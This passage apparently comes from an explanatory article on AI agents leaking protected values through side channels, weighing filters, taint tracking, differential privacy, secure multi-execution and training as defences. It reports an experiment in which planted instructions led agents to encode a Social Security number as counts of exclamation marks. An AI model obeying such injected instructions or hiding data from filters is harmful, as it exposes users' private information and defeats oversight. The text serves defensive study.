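A filter that searches for 42 finds nothing and can even create the leak. If it deletes every 42 from a long list of random two-digit numbers, 42 will probably be the only number missing.

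Filters also fail when an attacker chooses the encoding. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues planted instructions that made an agent write each digit of a nine-digit Social Security number as a number of exclamation marks. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model revealed it when asked directly. Gemini never wrote the number in plain text before encoding it, but Claude did in 69 of its 70 trials, so a filter that read this text could have caught the number there.

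Taint tracking that follows only copied values would miss the avoided number, because the model never copies it. A stricter version, which treats everything the model writes after reading the secret as secret, would stop the leak but also stop the agent from sending anyone a recipe. It would work only if someone had labelled the secret correctly. Fairoze and colleagues put the number in the operator's initial instructions, which FIDES labels as public by default.

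Differential privacy does not allow a model to avoid a secret number completely, whatever the value of ε. If a model writes 42 in 1% of cases when the secret is something else, and never when the secret is 42, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, but ε must limit it. With ε = 0.1 per number, the model would have to write 42 at least 0.9% of the time even when 42 is the secret. Operators may find it hard to accept that the agent must sometimes print the secret by chance. The ε values also add up, so 1,000 numbers at 0.1 each give a total of ε = 100, which guarantees practically nothing.

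Secure multi-execution stops the leak completely, and it has almost no downside here because writing a list of random numbers doesn't require the PIN. The operator can leave the PIN out of the run that writes the list, or replace it with a dummy. If the dummy is 17 and the model has to protect it, the model will avoid 17, and an observer who decodes the lists will learn 17 whatever the real PIN is.

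Fairoze and colleagues also suggest training models so that their output hardly changes with the protected value. Developers could do this for a short number by training a model to write every possible value equally often. But for a secret expressed in ordinary language, such as an illness or an adoption, nobody can list all the phrases whose frequency would have to stay the same. To keep such a secret out of an email, an operator has to decide, before the model starts writing, which memories it may read.
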